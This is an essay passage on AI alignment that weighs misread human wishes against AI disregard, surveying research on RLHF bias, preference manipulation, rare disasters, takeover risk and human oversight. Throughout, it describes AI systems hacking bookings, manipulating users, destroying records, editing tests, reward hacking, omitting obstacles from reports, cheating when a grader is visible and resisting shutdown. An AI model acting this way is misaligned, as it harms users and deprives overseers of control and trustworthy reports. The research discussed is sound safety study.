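When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The opposite reading adds little more than two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd readings are probably simpler than both, such as that the manager wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does, or that she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does.

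A realistic description is longer because it has to include how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. Their result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right description is the shortest.

Knowing how a person reached a decision can help show what they wanted. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her move is the same in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would show which outcome she wanted. With real people, the nearest equivalent is to ask them why they did something, and they often answer with a plausible theory.

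### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Nobody thinks the manager is trying to have bad evenings. People assume that others usually pursue what they want with some success, which rules out that reading. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgements all the time, but argue that the assumptions behind them, which they call normative assumptions, can't come from observing behaviour alone.

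In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two modest assumptions. The first was that people are close to rational. The second was that the observer knows what people want in some tasks and can learn their typical errors from those tasks. They also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student acted rationally might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep, while one who knows that people underestimate how long work takes will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time.

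The experiments used simulated people moving around a simple grid. Learning someone's biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the method needed an approximate planning program, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that an AI could deduce what people want if it knew both how they behave and how they are irrational. The same knowledge would presumably make people easier to manipulate.

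The Bradley–Terry formula makes the normative assumption that people are right more often than they are wrong. This rules out the opposite reading, that people are usually wrong, but the formula gives the wrong result whenever most raters make the same mistake.

Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave some examples in a talk called *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The model might hack the booking system and replace someone else's name with the user's, or it might persuade the user to eat somewhere else. Either way, the user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Similarly, someone who wants to overcome an addiction may give better ratings to replies that feed it.

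Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about the cards. Language models do have this kind of information, so her concern now is close to Yudkowsky's, that developers can't reliably turn the information in a model into the target of its training.

Developers could ask the model what people want. Dragan finds this promising, but the answers can depend on the wording. When asked to explain its answer, the model in her example rejected making people merely think they were happy, but it accepted this when asked only for a yes or no. She also recommends that models stay uncertain about what people want, so that they don't conclude from a few popular emojis that people want emojis everywhere. However, she warns that uncertainty doesn't solve the problem if the feedback is systematically biased.

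### Giving suspicious choices less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model's knowledge of psychology to correct the feedback. Instead of using one value of $\beta$ for all comparisons, they gave each comparison its own:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

$D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which the choice's weight, $\beta$, starts to fall substantially, and $k$ is how sharply it falls. Suppose 75 raters choose the wrong answer and 25 choose the right one. If $\beta$ is 0.2 for the wrong choices and 0.8 for the right ones, the 75 count roughly as 15 and the 25 as 20, so the right answer gets the higher score.

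The main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring. Simulated raters chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training on the feedback | 42.4% |
| After training with the same $\beta$ for every comparison | about 1.7% |
| After training with an adjusted $\beta$ | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better, as expected, since changing $\beta$ for all comparisons at once only rescales the scores. When the simulated raters were right half the time, the adjusted method reached 82.7% and the standard one 47.9%. In a much smaller test with 21 questions, the adjusted method did better than the other training methods, but its lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

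The method works only for biases that the judging model can recognise. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified over 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. The judge initially got the direction of some biases wrong, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse these errors. Those few examples were enough outside knowledge to resolve an ambiguity much like Armstrong and Mindermann's minus sign.

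That knowledge was available because every question had a correct answer, but ordinary requests often don't have one. A rater who prefers the kinder reply to a business plan may be swayed by flattery, or may think that a nervous beginner needs encouragement. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model decides that people's choices don't reflect what they want.

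### Where a loss happens and where it began

Suppose the person with the business plan asks plainly for honest criticism and gets praise. The ideal reader would have criticised the plan, so the whole loss counts toward the AI-side gap. But the AI may have learned to praise from raters who would have preferred criticism if they had thought for longer. In that case, part of the measured AI-side gap began as a human-side gap, usually among different people from those who later suffer the loss.

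This can change which gap looks larger. In the flight example with one question allowed, the AI-side gap was 32 points and the human-side gap was 18. Most of the misreading came from the agent's failure to ask about Friday. Su and Cardie attribute this kind of reluctance to ask to training that rewards answers people find helpful. If 8 of the AI's 32 points came from raters' hasty preference for finished answers, sorting the losses by origin would attribute 24 points to the AI and 26 to people.

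Nobody has measured how much of the AI-side gap began with people's unclear wants, but some of it clearly didn't. Automatic graders, such as tests for computer code, now do part of the scoring, and an agent that edits its tests didn't learn to do so from a confused rater. Somebody left a loophole in the grader, but people can know what they want and still design a bad test.

### When an AI changes what people want

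AI systems can also affect what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people in Britain. The researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, and some participants talked to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, and the four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

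Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings like those developers typically train on overestimate how much people will approve, in the long run, of a model that tries to befriend them. A model trained on first impressions would probably do this too much, and its users might want more of it while enjoying it less.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when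 the conversations turned personal.

People may have learned something, since anyone who expects a cold reply and gets a kind one has good reason to reconsider. Learning explains the results from Kirk and colleagues less well, because participants came to want AI companionship more while finding the conversations less appealing.

Developers can reward this kind of influence unintentionally. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system that could turn its user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy theory it shows him, so the system loses 100 points. After that he likes them, and the system gains 100 points for each one. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will always convert him, even though he originally never wanted to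 see such material.

A therapy chatbot that scored everything by its user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. Each one either let the AI influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be practical.

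*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI may move someone's preferences away from how they would have developed under some baseline. Nobody can observe that baseline for an individual, but randomised trials can estimate it for a group.

This kind of influence can make both gaps look smaller than they are. In Dragan's example, the model talks the user into another restaurant, and the user ends up satisfied with the booking. A researcher who asked only afterwards would find neither gap. Asking people what they want before they talk to the AI would reveal the change, but it wouldn't show whether the AI had misled them or told them about a better restaurant.

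## Rare disasters and more capable systems

The studies that compare the two gaps give agents tasks such as scheduling meetings and fixing software, where the worst result is usually a failed task. In real use, some failures do far more harm than others, and a few thousand tests will probably miss the worst ones.

### One failure in a million

Suppose people make a million requests, scored as in the flight example, where a perfect booking is worth 100 points. They lose 5 points each on 60% of the requests because they hadn't decided what they wanted or hadn't said it, and 10 points each on 10% because of the AI's ordinary mistakes. On one request, an agent knowingly exceeds its instructions and destroys a hospital's only copy of its patient records, a loss of 10 million points.

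| Source of the loss | Requests affected | Points lost each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human side | 600,000 | 5 | 3 million |
| AI side, ordinary mistakes | 100,000 | 10 | 1 million |
| AI side, the hospital | 1 | 10 million | 10 million |

Without the hospital disaster, the human-side gap is three times as large as the AI-side gap and affects six times as many requests. Including it makes the AI-side gap nearly four times as large as the human-side gap. The AI-side gap becomes the larger one once the disaster's penalty exceeds 2 million points, the value of 20,000 perfect flights.

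Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a failure. If it happens once in a million runs, it would have had about a 2% chance of appearing in the 20,160 runs of *AM-Bench*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million runs without one such failure, under conditions where it could happen. Which gap is larger depends heavily on this rate. If the agent destroys the records once in a billion requests, the expected loss per million requests falls to 10,000 points, and the human-side gap is again larger.

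This is one reason to be wary of such sums. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) accepts them for pandemics. A 2019 report warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. But the essay strongly disagrees with extending this reasoning to human extinction caused by AI. Past pandemics give some basis for estimating a probability, but there is no comparable record of AI takeovers.

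Paul Christiano, who thinks the risk is high, agrees that no one can calculate its probability from a model or a comparable set of past events. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. The philosopher Will MacAskill puts it at 1–40% in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about his review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. These estimates are opinions about future systems, but even a 1% chance of a takeover would outweigh any plausible loss from vague requests for flights and dinners.

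A disaster could come from an AI that nearly always does what people intend. Rohan Subramani raises this possibility in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), where "x-risk" means the risk of an existential catastrophe. He is about 90% confident that, on the vast majority of inputs, today's AIs strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users intend. He still thinks misbehaviour on the few remaining inputs could carry a risk of more than 10% of such a catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied, without much confidence, that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale goals nobody intended.

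One experiment shows how narrow a model's bad behaviour can be. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", in the worst training environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but was no worse than the ordinary model when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible, so a safety test without a visible grader would have found nothing unusual.

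### A wish that nobody had thought through

The severity of harm can also be a reason to think that people not knowing what they want is the larger gap. Suppose an education ministry asks an AI to raise the maths scores of 10 million children as much as it can. The AI designs excellent lessons, which fill the children's afternoons. It warns the ministry and the parents about the lost free time, and they say they don't mind. Ten years later, after seeing a country where children kept their afternoons free, most of the families wish they had chosen differently.

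A loss of 1 point per child comes to 10 million points, as much as the hospital disaster. The AI understood the request, asked the right question and did what people told it to. An ideal reader would have done the same, so the whole loss counts toward the human-side gap. If one request in a million leads to a loss like this, and none leads to one like the hospital disaster, the human-side gap is 13 million points and the AI-side gap is 1 million.

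A ministry without AI might have had the same idea, but it would probably have carried it out slowly and unevenly, and some families would have noticed the harm before it reached everyone. A capable and obedient AI could remove that delay. This is conjecture, but MacAskill has a similar worry about the long run. He says in the same comment that he expects people to botch the future even if alignment goes well.

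Neither gap measures deliberate harm, because both take what the user wants as the standard. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others than of AI wiping out humanity. A dictator who asks for a list of dissidents knows what he wants, says so clearly and gets it, so both gaps are zero even though the harm is immense. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether people's wants should be the standard, pointing out that some people are sociopaths and sadists.

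### Aiming a powerful AI at anything

Yudkowsky expects the disaster because of how hard he thinks it is to get a very powerful AI to pursue any goal people choose, however crude, rather than because human wishes are unclear. He thinks capturing human values exactly is even harder, and that nobody could do it on the first attempt. But he would settle for an AI that could do some vast, decisive engineering job with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people.

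His colleagues at MIRI use a thought experiment in which the task is to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Nobody has to work out what they want, so the human-side gap is zero, but the problem is still unsolved. According to MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), people often respond with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations. The post predicts that the first artificial minds will be tangles of competing tendencies with no clear place to put a goal, and that their eventual behavior will depend on how they resolve those tensions. The post states this view without arguing for it.

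Yudkowsky argues that because training rewards behaviour, an AI that behaves well in training may still have a different goal from the one its developers intended. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception. He adds that developers have to train an AI where its mistakes are survivable and then rely on the lessons holding where they are not. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training example and goes wrong elsewhere, so he expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states MIRI's conclusion that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably mean human extinction.

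MacAskill objects to one common argument for this conclusion, that most possible goals are bad ones. He argues that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this is little guide to his chances of hitting it when he aims. One reply from the other side is that AI developers are like someone aiming a musket at a target beyond the Moon. On this view, they could try to align an AI with human values by writing the values down, which philosophers have failed to do for millennia, or by training the AI to work them out for itself. Training would require something to train on that reliably produces the motive to work them out, and according to the reply, no laboratory has it. Copying human behaviour wouldn't do, because behaviour comes from "a chaotic muddle of inconsistent drives", which the AI would have to want to untangle.

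This reply combines much of the strong form of the claim, that people have no settled want to express, with the view that the main obstacle is the AI. The two are compatible because people's wants can be muddled while the larger danger is that a powerful AI doesn't care about sorting them out.

The reply also includes a concession that people who see a third option may disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers one in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He would build AIs that follow instructions safely and reject any chance to seize power, instead of AIs that people could trust to run the future. Such an AI's motives can be strange or flawed as long as it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He also doubts the comparison with evolution, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have made their goal, whereas language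 models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of obedience works against goal-directed reasoning, because an AI can't finish its task once people switch it off. MIRI tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would accept being switched off.

People not knowing what they want matters more under Carlsmith's proposal. An AI that follows instructions is limited by the wants behind them, so the ministry's mistake becomes the typical failure. But Carlsmith still considers the AI side unsettled, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power.

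### The case for optimism

Some researchers think current alignment methods will mostly be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn human values from the text they train on, so developers have less to teach them. He also thinks AI improves smoothly enough for developers to learn from many failures, contrary to Yudkowsky's view that the first serious failure will be the last.

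In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso discusses a simulated trading agent that made illegal trades under pressure from its managers. Prompts that strongly discouraged such trades reduced the rate to nearly zero, and prompts that encouraged them raised it to nearly 100%. He thinks the managers' messages could reasonably be read as asking for the trades, because they hinted at them while leaving room for denial. He expects more capable models to do better in cases like this, but other models have kept cheating after a plain instruction to stop.

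Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives more direct evidence in *Alignment is not solved*. He describes tests in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour in another and a third judges the result. Claude models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved around the same time. Leike doesn't think this settles the matter, because researchers can still read and understand what today's models produce. He calls this doing alignment "on easy mode". He hopes to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the work.

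Part of that plan already works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks to score the results. Leike reports little progress in supervising AI on hard tasks that nobody can score reliably.

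The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came after Leike's post, and people disagree about what it means. Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compares many such incidents to crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. Christiano thinks the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents had no ambition to take over and didn't treat people as obstacles.

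Both sides can accept that current models usually behave well. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most of them seem pretty well aligned, but that he is still very worried about later ones. Franzen reports that Hubinger now puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%. The main question is whether good behaviour carries over to systems whose work people can't check, and tests on today's models can't show whether it does.

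### What improves when AI does

Working out what someone means is a skill, so misreading will probably decrease as models improve, though how fast is unknown. The evidence for this is indirect. Newer models are better at finding out what simulated clients require, and training can improve the questions they ask. But in *AM-Bench*, the models that did best on complete requests did not do best on incomplete ones, and no study seems to have tracked misreading alone across several generations of models.

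Disregard has no such obvious direction. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, treats each kind of misbehaviour separately and models the work needed to bring it down to a fixed target as

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the model, $a$ sets the starting level, and $\alpha$ is how fast the work grows. If the budget for corrections grows in proportion to the model, corrections take a shrinking share of it when $\alpha$ is below 1 and a growing share when $\alpha$ is above 1. Canale measured the computing power needed to correct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

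| Behaviour | Estimated $\alpha$ | Work for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Stating a wish for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | 3.0 times |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 0.89 | 7.8 times |

The last estimate is too uncertain to show whether size helps, and Canale makes no claim about the leading models. Canale also proves that if the costs add up, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates the total. Suppose that correcting flattery costs ten times as much as correcting deception in a small model, but $\alpha$ is 0.5 for flattery and 1.2 for deception. Correcting deception becomes more costly than correcting flattery only once the model is about 27 times larger, so a developer who tracked only the total could miss the rising cost of deception for a long time.

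Other experiments found mixed effects of model size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited flawed rewards less, but the largest one still did so in 11.9% of cases under the better reward design. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that one kind of training often suppressed reward hacking in smaller models but never did at 70 billion parameters, where it made reward hacking worse on average. The same training reduced a different kind of misalignment in every run at that size. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) concludes that size has no fixed effect on safety.

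Progress in recent models has been uneven. On one of OpenAI's tests, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, but the newer model's written reasoning was harder to monitor. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview.

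More capable models are also better at recognising tests, which makes these figures harder to interpret. They could be too high or too low. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

A falling rate of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee less harm, because people give better models more important work. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also noted that it was more capable and that people used it more autonomously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with a mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would. This is probably because clients follow the expert up harder mountains. The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% is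 a factor of about 5.5, so expected harm would still rise if the average failure did six times as much damage.

The kind of failure matters too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

An agent that picks the same wrong flight every time has high bias, and one that picks a different flight each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones variance's share of the error stayed constant or grew. The researchers therefore expect future AIs to cause something like industrial accidents more often than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

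That is some evidence against the disaster Yudkowsky describes, but not against one like the hospital's, since an accident can be irreversible. The evidence also may not hold for more capable systems. The MIRI post also predicts that the first artificial minds will be a mess, and that they will settle on a goal only as they approach superintelligence. The models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are far too weak to test that prediction.

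A better model only brings the actual AI closer to the ideal reader, so it doesn't by itself shrink either part of the human-side gap. The ideal reader can recover more of what the traveller has settled but left unsaid if it has more context, such as a longer record of her trips, or if she tolerates more questions. But no record contains what she hasn't settled, so a longer one won't help the ideal reader find it.

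The loss from unsettled wants could grow as systems become more capable, though this is conjecture. An agent that only books flights involves few decisions on which the traveller has no opinion. One that can plan her whole year offers better results, but it also involves many more decisions she has never considered. If the best possible result rises from 100 points to 300, and the best result from her formed want rises from 85 to 220, the loss from what she hasn't settled grows from 15 points to 80, even though she knows her own mind as well as before.

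A more capable AI could help her make up her mind by showing her alternatives she wouldn't have thought of. So far the evidence for this is thin. People rated the *DiscoverLLM* model only slightly higher than an untrained one, and the trials by Kirk and colleagues show that an AI can change what people want without making them better off. If helping people decide becomes part of an assistant's job, any loss it could have prevented this way will count toward the AI-side gap, just as its failure to ask about Friday does.

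## What follows for research priorities

Additional research effort should go where it removes the most loss, which depends on the size of each gap, how far research can shrink it, and who is already working on it. A hospital, for example, may save more lives by spending its next pound on a rarer disease with a better treatment than on the disease that kills the most patients. So even if someone measured both gaps and found that the human-side gap was larger, it wouldn't follow that research effort should go there.

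If a gap has size $G$ and one more unit of effort shrinks it by a share $s$, that unit removes $G \times s$ points. In the flight example with no questions allowed, the human-side gap was 30 points and the AI-side gap was 20. Suppose a unit of effort shrinks the human-side gap by 5% or the AI-side gap by 15%. It then removes 1.5 points on the human side or 3 points on the AI side, so it should go to the AI side, even though that gap is smaller. With those percentages, the next unit should go to the human side only if the human-side gap is more than three times as large as the AI-side gap.

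The best choice changes as the work goes on, because each unit leaves a smaller gap for the next one to shrink. The fifth unit on the AI side removes about 1.6 points. A sixth would remove only 1.3, which is less than the 1.5 still available on the human side. Someone with ten units to spend therefore does best by splitting them:

| How the ten units are spent | Human-side gap left | AI-side gap left | Total left |
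|---|---|---|---|
| All on the human side | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| All on the AI side | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Four on the human side, six on the AI side | 24 | 8 | 32 |

Other people's plans matter for the same reason. Suppose AI companies will do the first five units of AI-side work whatever anyone else does, because agents that make mistakes lose customers. A charity should then give its first unit to the human side, even though a funder with the same estimates but acting alone would be right to start with the AI side.

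The percentages here are made up, and the real ones are probably harder to estimate than the sizes of the gaps. Those sizes also have to account for rare disasters, which could make the AI-side gap far larger than 20 points.

### Each kind of work depends on the other

Progress on either gap makes progress on the other more valuable, which the rule so far ignores. Suppose a new tool helps the traveller settle and state details that would be worth 20 points if the AI acted on them. She gains 18 points on average if the AI follows her wishes 90% of the time, but only 10 if it follows them half the time. When agents often ignore stated limits, as some of the models in Gray Swan's tests did, it makes sense to fix that early.

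Another problem with the claim that effort should move from training methods to helping people express their wants is that these are often the same activity. For example, the small model that asked programmers about missing details learned to do so through training, as did the DiscoverLLM model, which helps people whose wants are still vague. Whether such work closes the human-side gap or the AI-side gap depends on how many questions the ideal reader may ask, but the user gets the same benefit either way. A funder who moved money away from training methods would cut some of the most promising work on unclear requests.

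Researchers still have to make some choices between the two problems. An experiment on how people form preferences does little to stop an agent from tampering with its tests, and better monitoring of agents doesn't help the office manager decide whether she minds noise.

Work on one side can also make the other worse. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that are all called alignment: getting AI to do tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society, and preventing AI from taking over. Making a model invent fewer facts helps with the first two. But someone worried about a takeover might object, because it also makes the model more competent, and a competent AI with bad goals is more dangerous. The same objection could apply to an AI that is very good at helping people work out what they want, since it would probably also be good at steering them.

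### The case for studying people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) made an early case for research on people. Developers were planning to train AI by asking people many questions about what they value. If people always answered reliably, the only uncertainties would be about machine learning. But people have biases, lack relevant knowledge and can't think through every consequence, and the way someone asks a question affects how good the answer is. Irving and Askell argued that only experiments on people could show how serious these problems were, and that most AI safety researchers didn't know how to run them.

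Their target was the answer a person would give if someone pointed out their biases and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. This is close to everything the person wants, including what they haven't settled yet. They admitted that this answer may not be well defined for real people, and the strong form of the claim raises the same difficulty.

Their main example is a training method called debate. Two AIs argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the AI that won. In one illustration, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought of passports, so a debate can help someone make up their mind as well as teach an AI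 what they prefer.

Whether debate works depends on the judge. The honest side can expose the other's mistakes if the judge is good, but a biased judge rewards whichever AI plays to the bias. Irving and Askell suspected, though they called it only an intuition, that debate improves people's judgement above some threshold of ability and worsens it below that. In an informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a judge who didn't. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions.

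Irving and Askell had some reason to think that people could become better judges. In Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, a short training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later, and Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in a similar way. They proposed having people play the AI debaters because the AI of 2019 couldn't argue in ordinary language. AI can now do that, but researchers still need people to be the judges.

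Irving is now chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and AISI has taken up the argument. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), point out that developers rely on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data and rating answers to auditing finished systems and overseeing them at work. Yet researchers have hardly examined how people make these judgements. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision, which could affect everyday cases like these:

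| Bottleneck | How it might show up |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A rater in a hurry prefers the answer that praises a bad business plan |
| Plural and contested values | Parents at one school want different things from its AI tutor |
| Limited attention and throughput | One employee has to approve 5,000 agent actions a day |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | The office manager can't picture the evening she would have had in a quieter restaurant |
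| Expertise-limited verification | A tenant can't tell whether an AI's draft lease would hold up in court |

Only part of this supports the claim that people not knowing what they want is the larger gap. The manager doesn't know what she wants, but the tenant knows he wants a valid lease and can't check whether he has one. If the lease is bad, the loss counts toward the AI-side gap, even though better human checking could have prevented it. The label "a human problem" therefore covers a lot of work that would mainly shrink the AI-side gap.

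AISI's research agenda has a similar emphasis. *Cognitive Science* asks, among other things, whether developers should give more weight to ratings that people feel confident about, whether people rate better after a discussion, and whether they ignore AI advice or follow it too readily. For these problems, it assumes that each AI output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover. That assumption suits computer code, which either works or doesn't, but not a request from someone who hasn't settled on what they want, because there is then no true quality to discover.

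AISI researchers do recognise this. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that human values depend on context and change over time. They ask what new approaches to alignment this requires and how talking to AI changes people's values. But these are questions for a workshop to discuss, and so far the agenda has more experiments on how people judge than on how they come to want things.

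### The case for making AI directable first

Others would first make sure that AI can be pointed at any goal at all. In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, the blogger Roko calls this *aimability*, which means getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad. He distinguishes it from *goalcraft*, which means choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. Roko thinks almost all technical alignment work is about aimability, partly because progress on a measurable problem is easier to show and publish.

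Roko traces this order of priorities to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who decided early in the field's history that people should put off discussing what a world with superintelligent AI ought to be like. Yudkowsky expected the discussion to turn into political arguments and waste time needed for work on controlling the AI. Roko thinks this was probably right then but isn't any longer, because many people now work on aimability and it may be easier than Yudkowsky believed. The post is therefore a case for more work on goals, although its distinction between aimability and goals also explains why someone might leave goals until later.

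According to Roko, researchers can work on either task without knowing much about the other, just as an engineer can design a car engine without knowing where anyone will drive. That is plausible if people can simply tell a finished AI what they want. But developers currently teach AI what to do partly through people's ratings, so if people often misjudge what they want, their mistakes will also distort what the AI learns to do.

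Goalcraft also differs somewhat from closing the human-side gap. It is mainly about which goals are good for everyone, whereas the traveller only needs to work out whether she minds missing the last train. Someone could think that humanity should postpone its biggest moral questions and still want AI to help the traveller with her question.

A stronger argument for the AI side is that avoiding a catastrophe doesn't require a full account of what people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues that openly makes this assumption. Burns and colleagues hoped to align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to prevent the worst outcomes without first settling hard questions about human values. Nearly everyone wants to survive, however unsure they are about other things. If such an AI were safe, it could then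 help with the questions people hadn't settled.

This plan still depends on human judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that if AI agents take over more and more alignment research, people might end up confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear tests of success. Others, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a more powerful AI, have no clear test, and people's judgement on them is systematically flawed. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

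Combining evidence is one of these difficult tasks. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. Reviewers who can't tell which situation they are in could be wrong by a factor of a billion. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for research by AI agents, because the agents often share training data and even an underlying model.

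The argument is about people's ability to check research, and it doesn't show that people not knowing what they want is the obstacle. Still, it makes a strict order of "AI first, people later" hard to follow, because researchers need to know the limits of human judgement before they can trust their results on AI.

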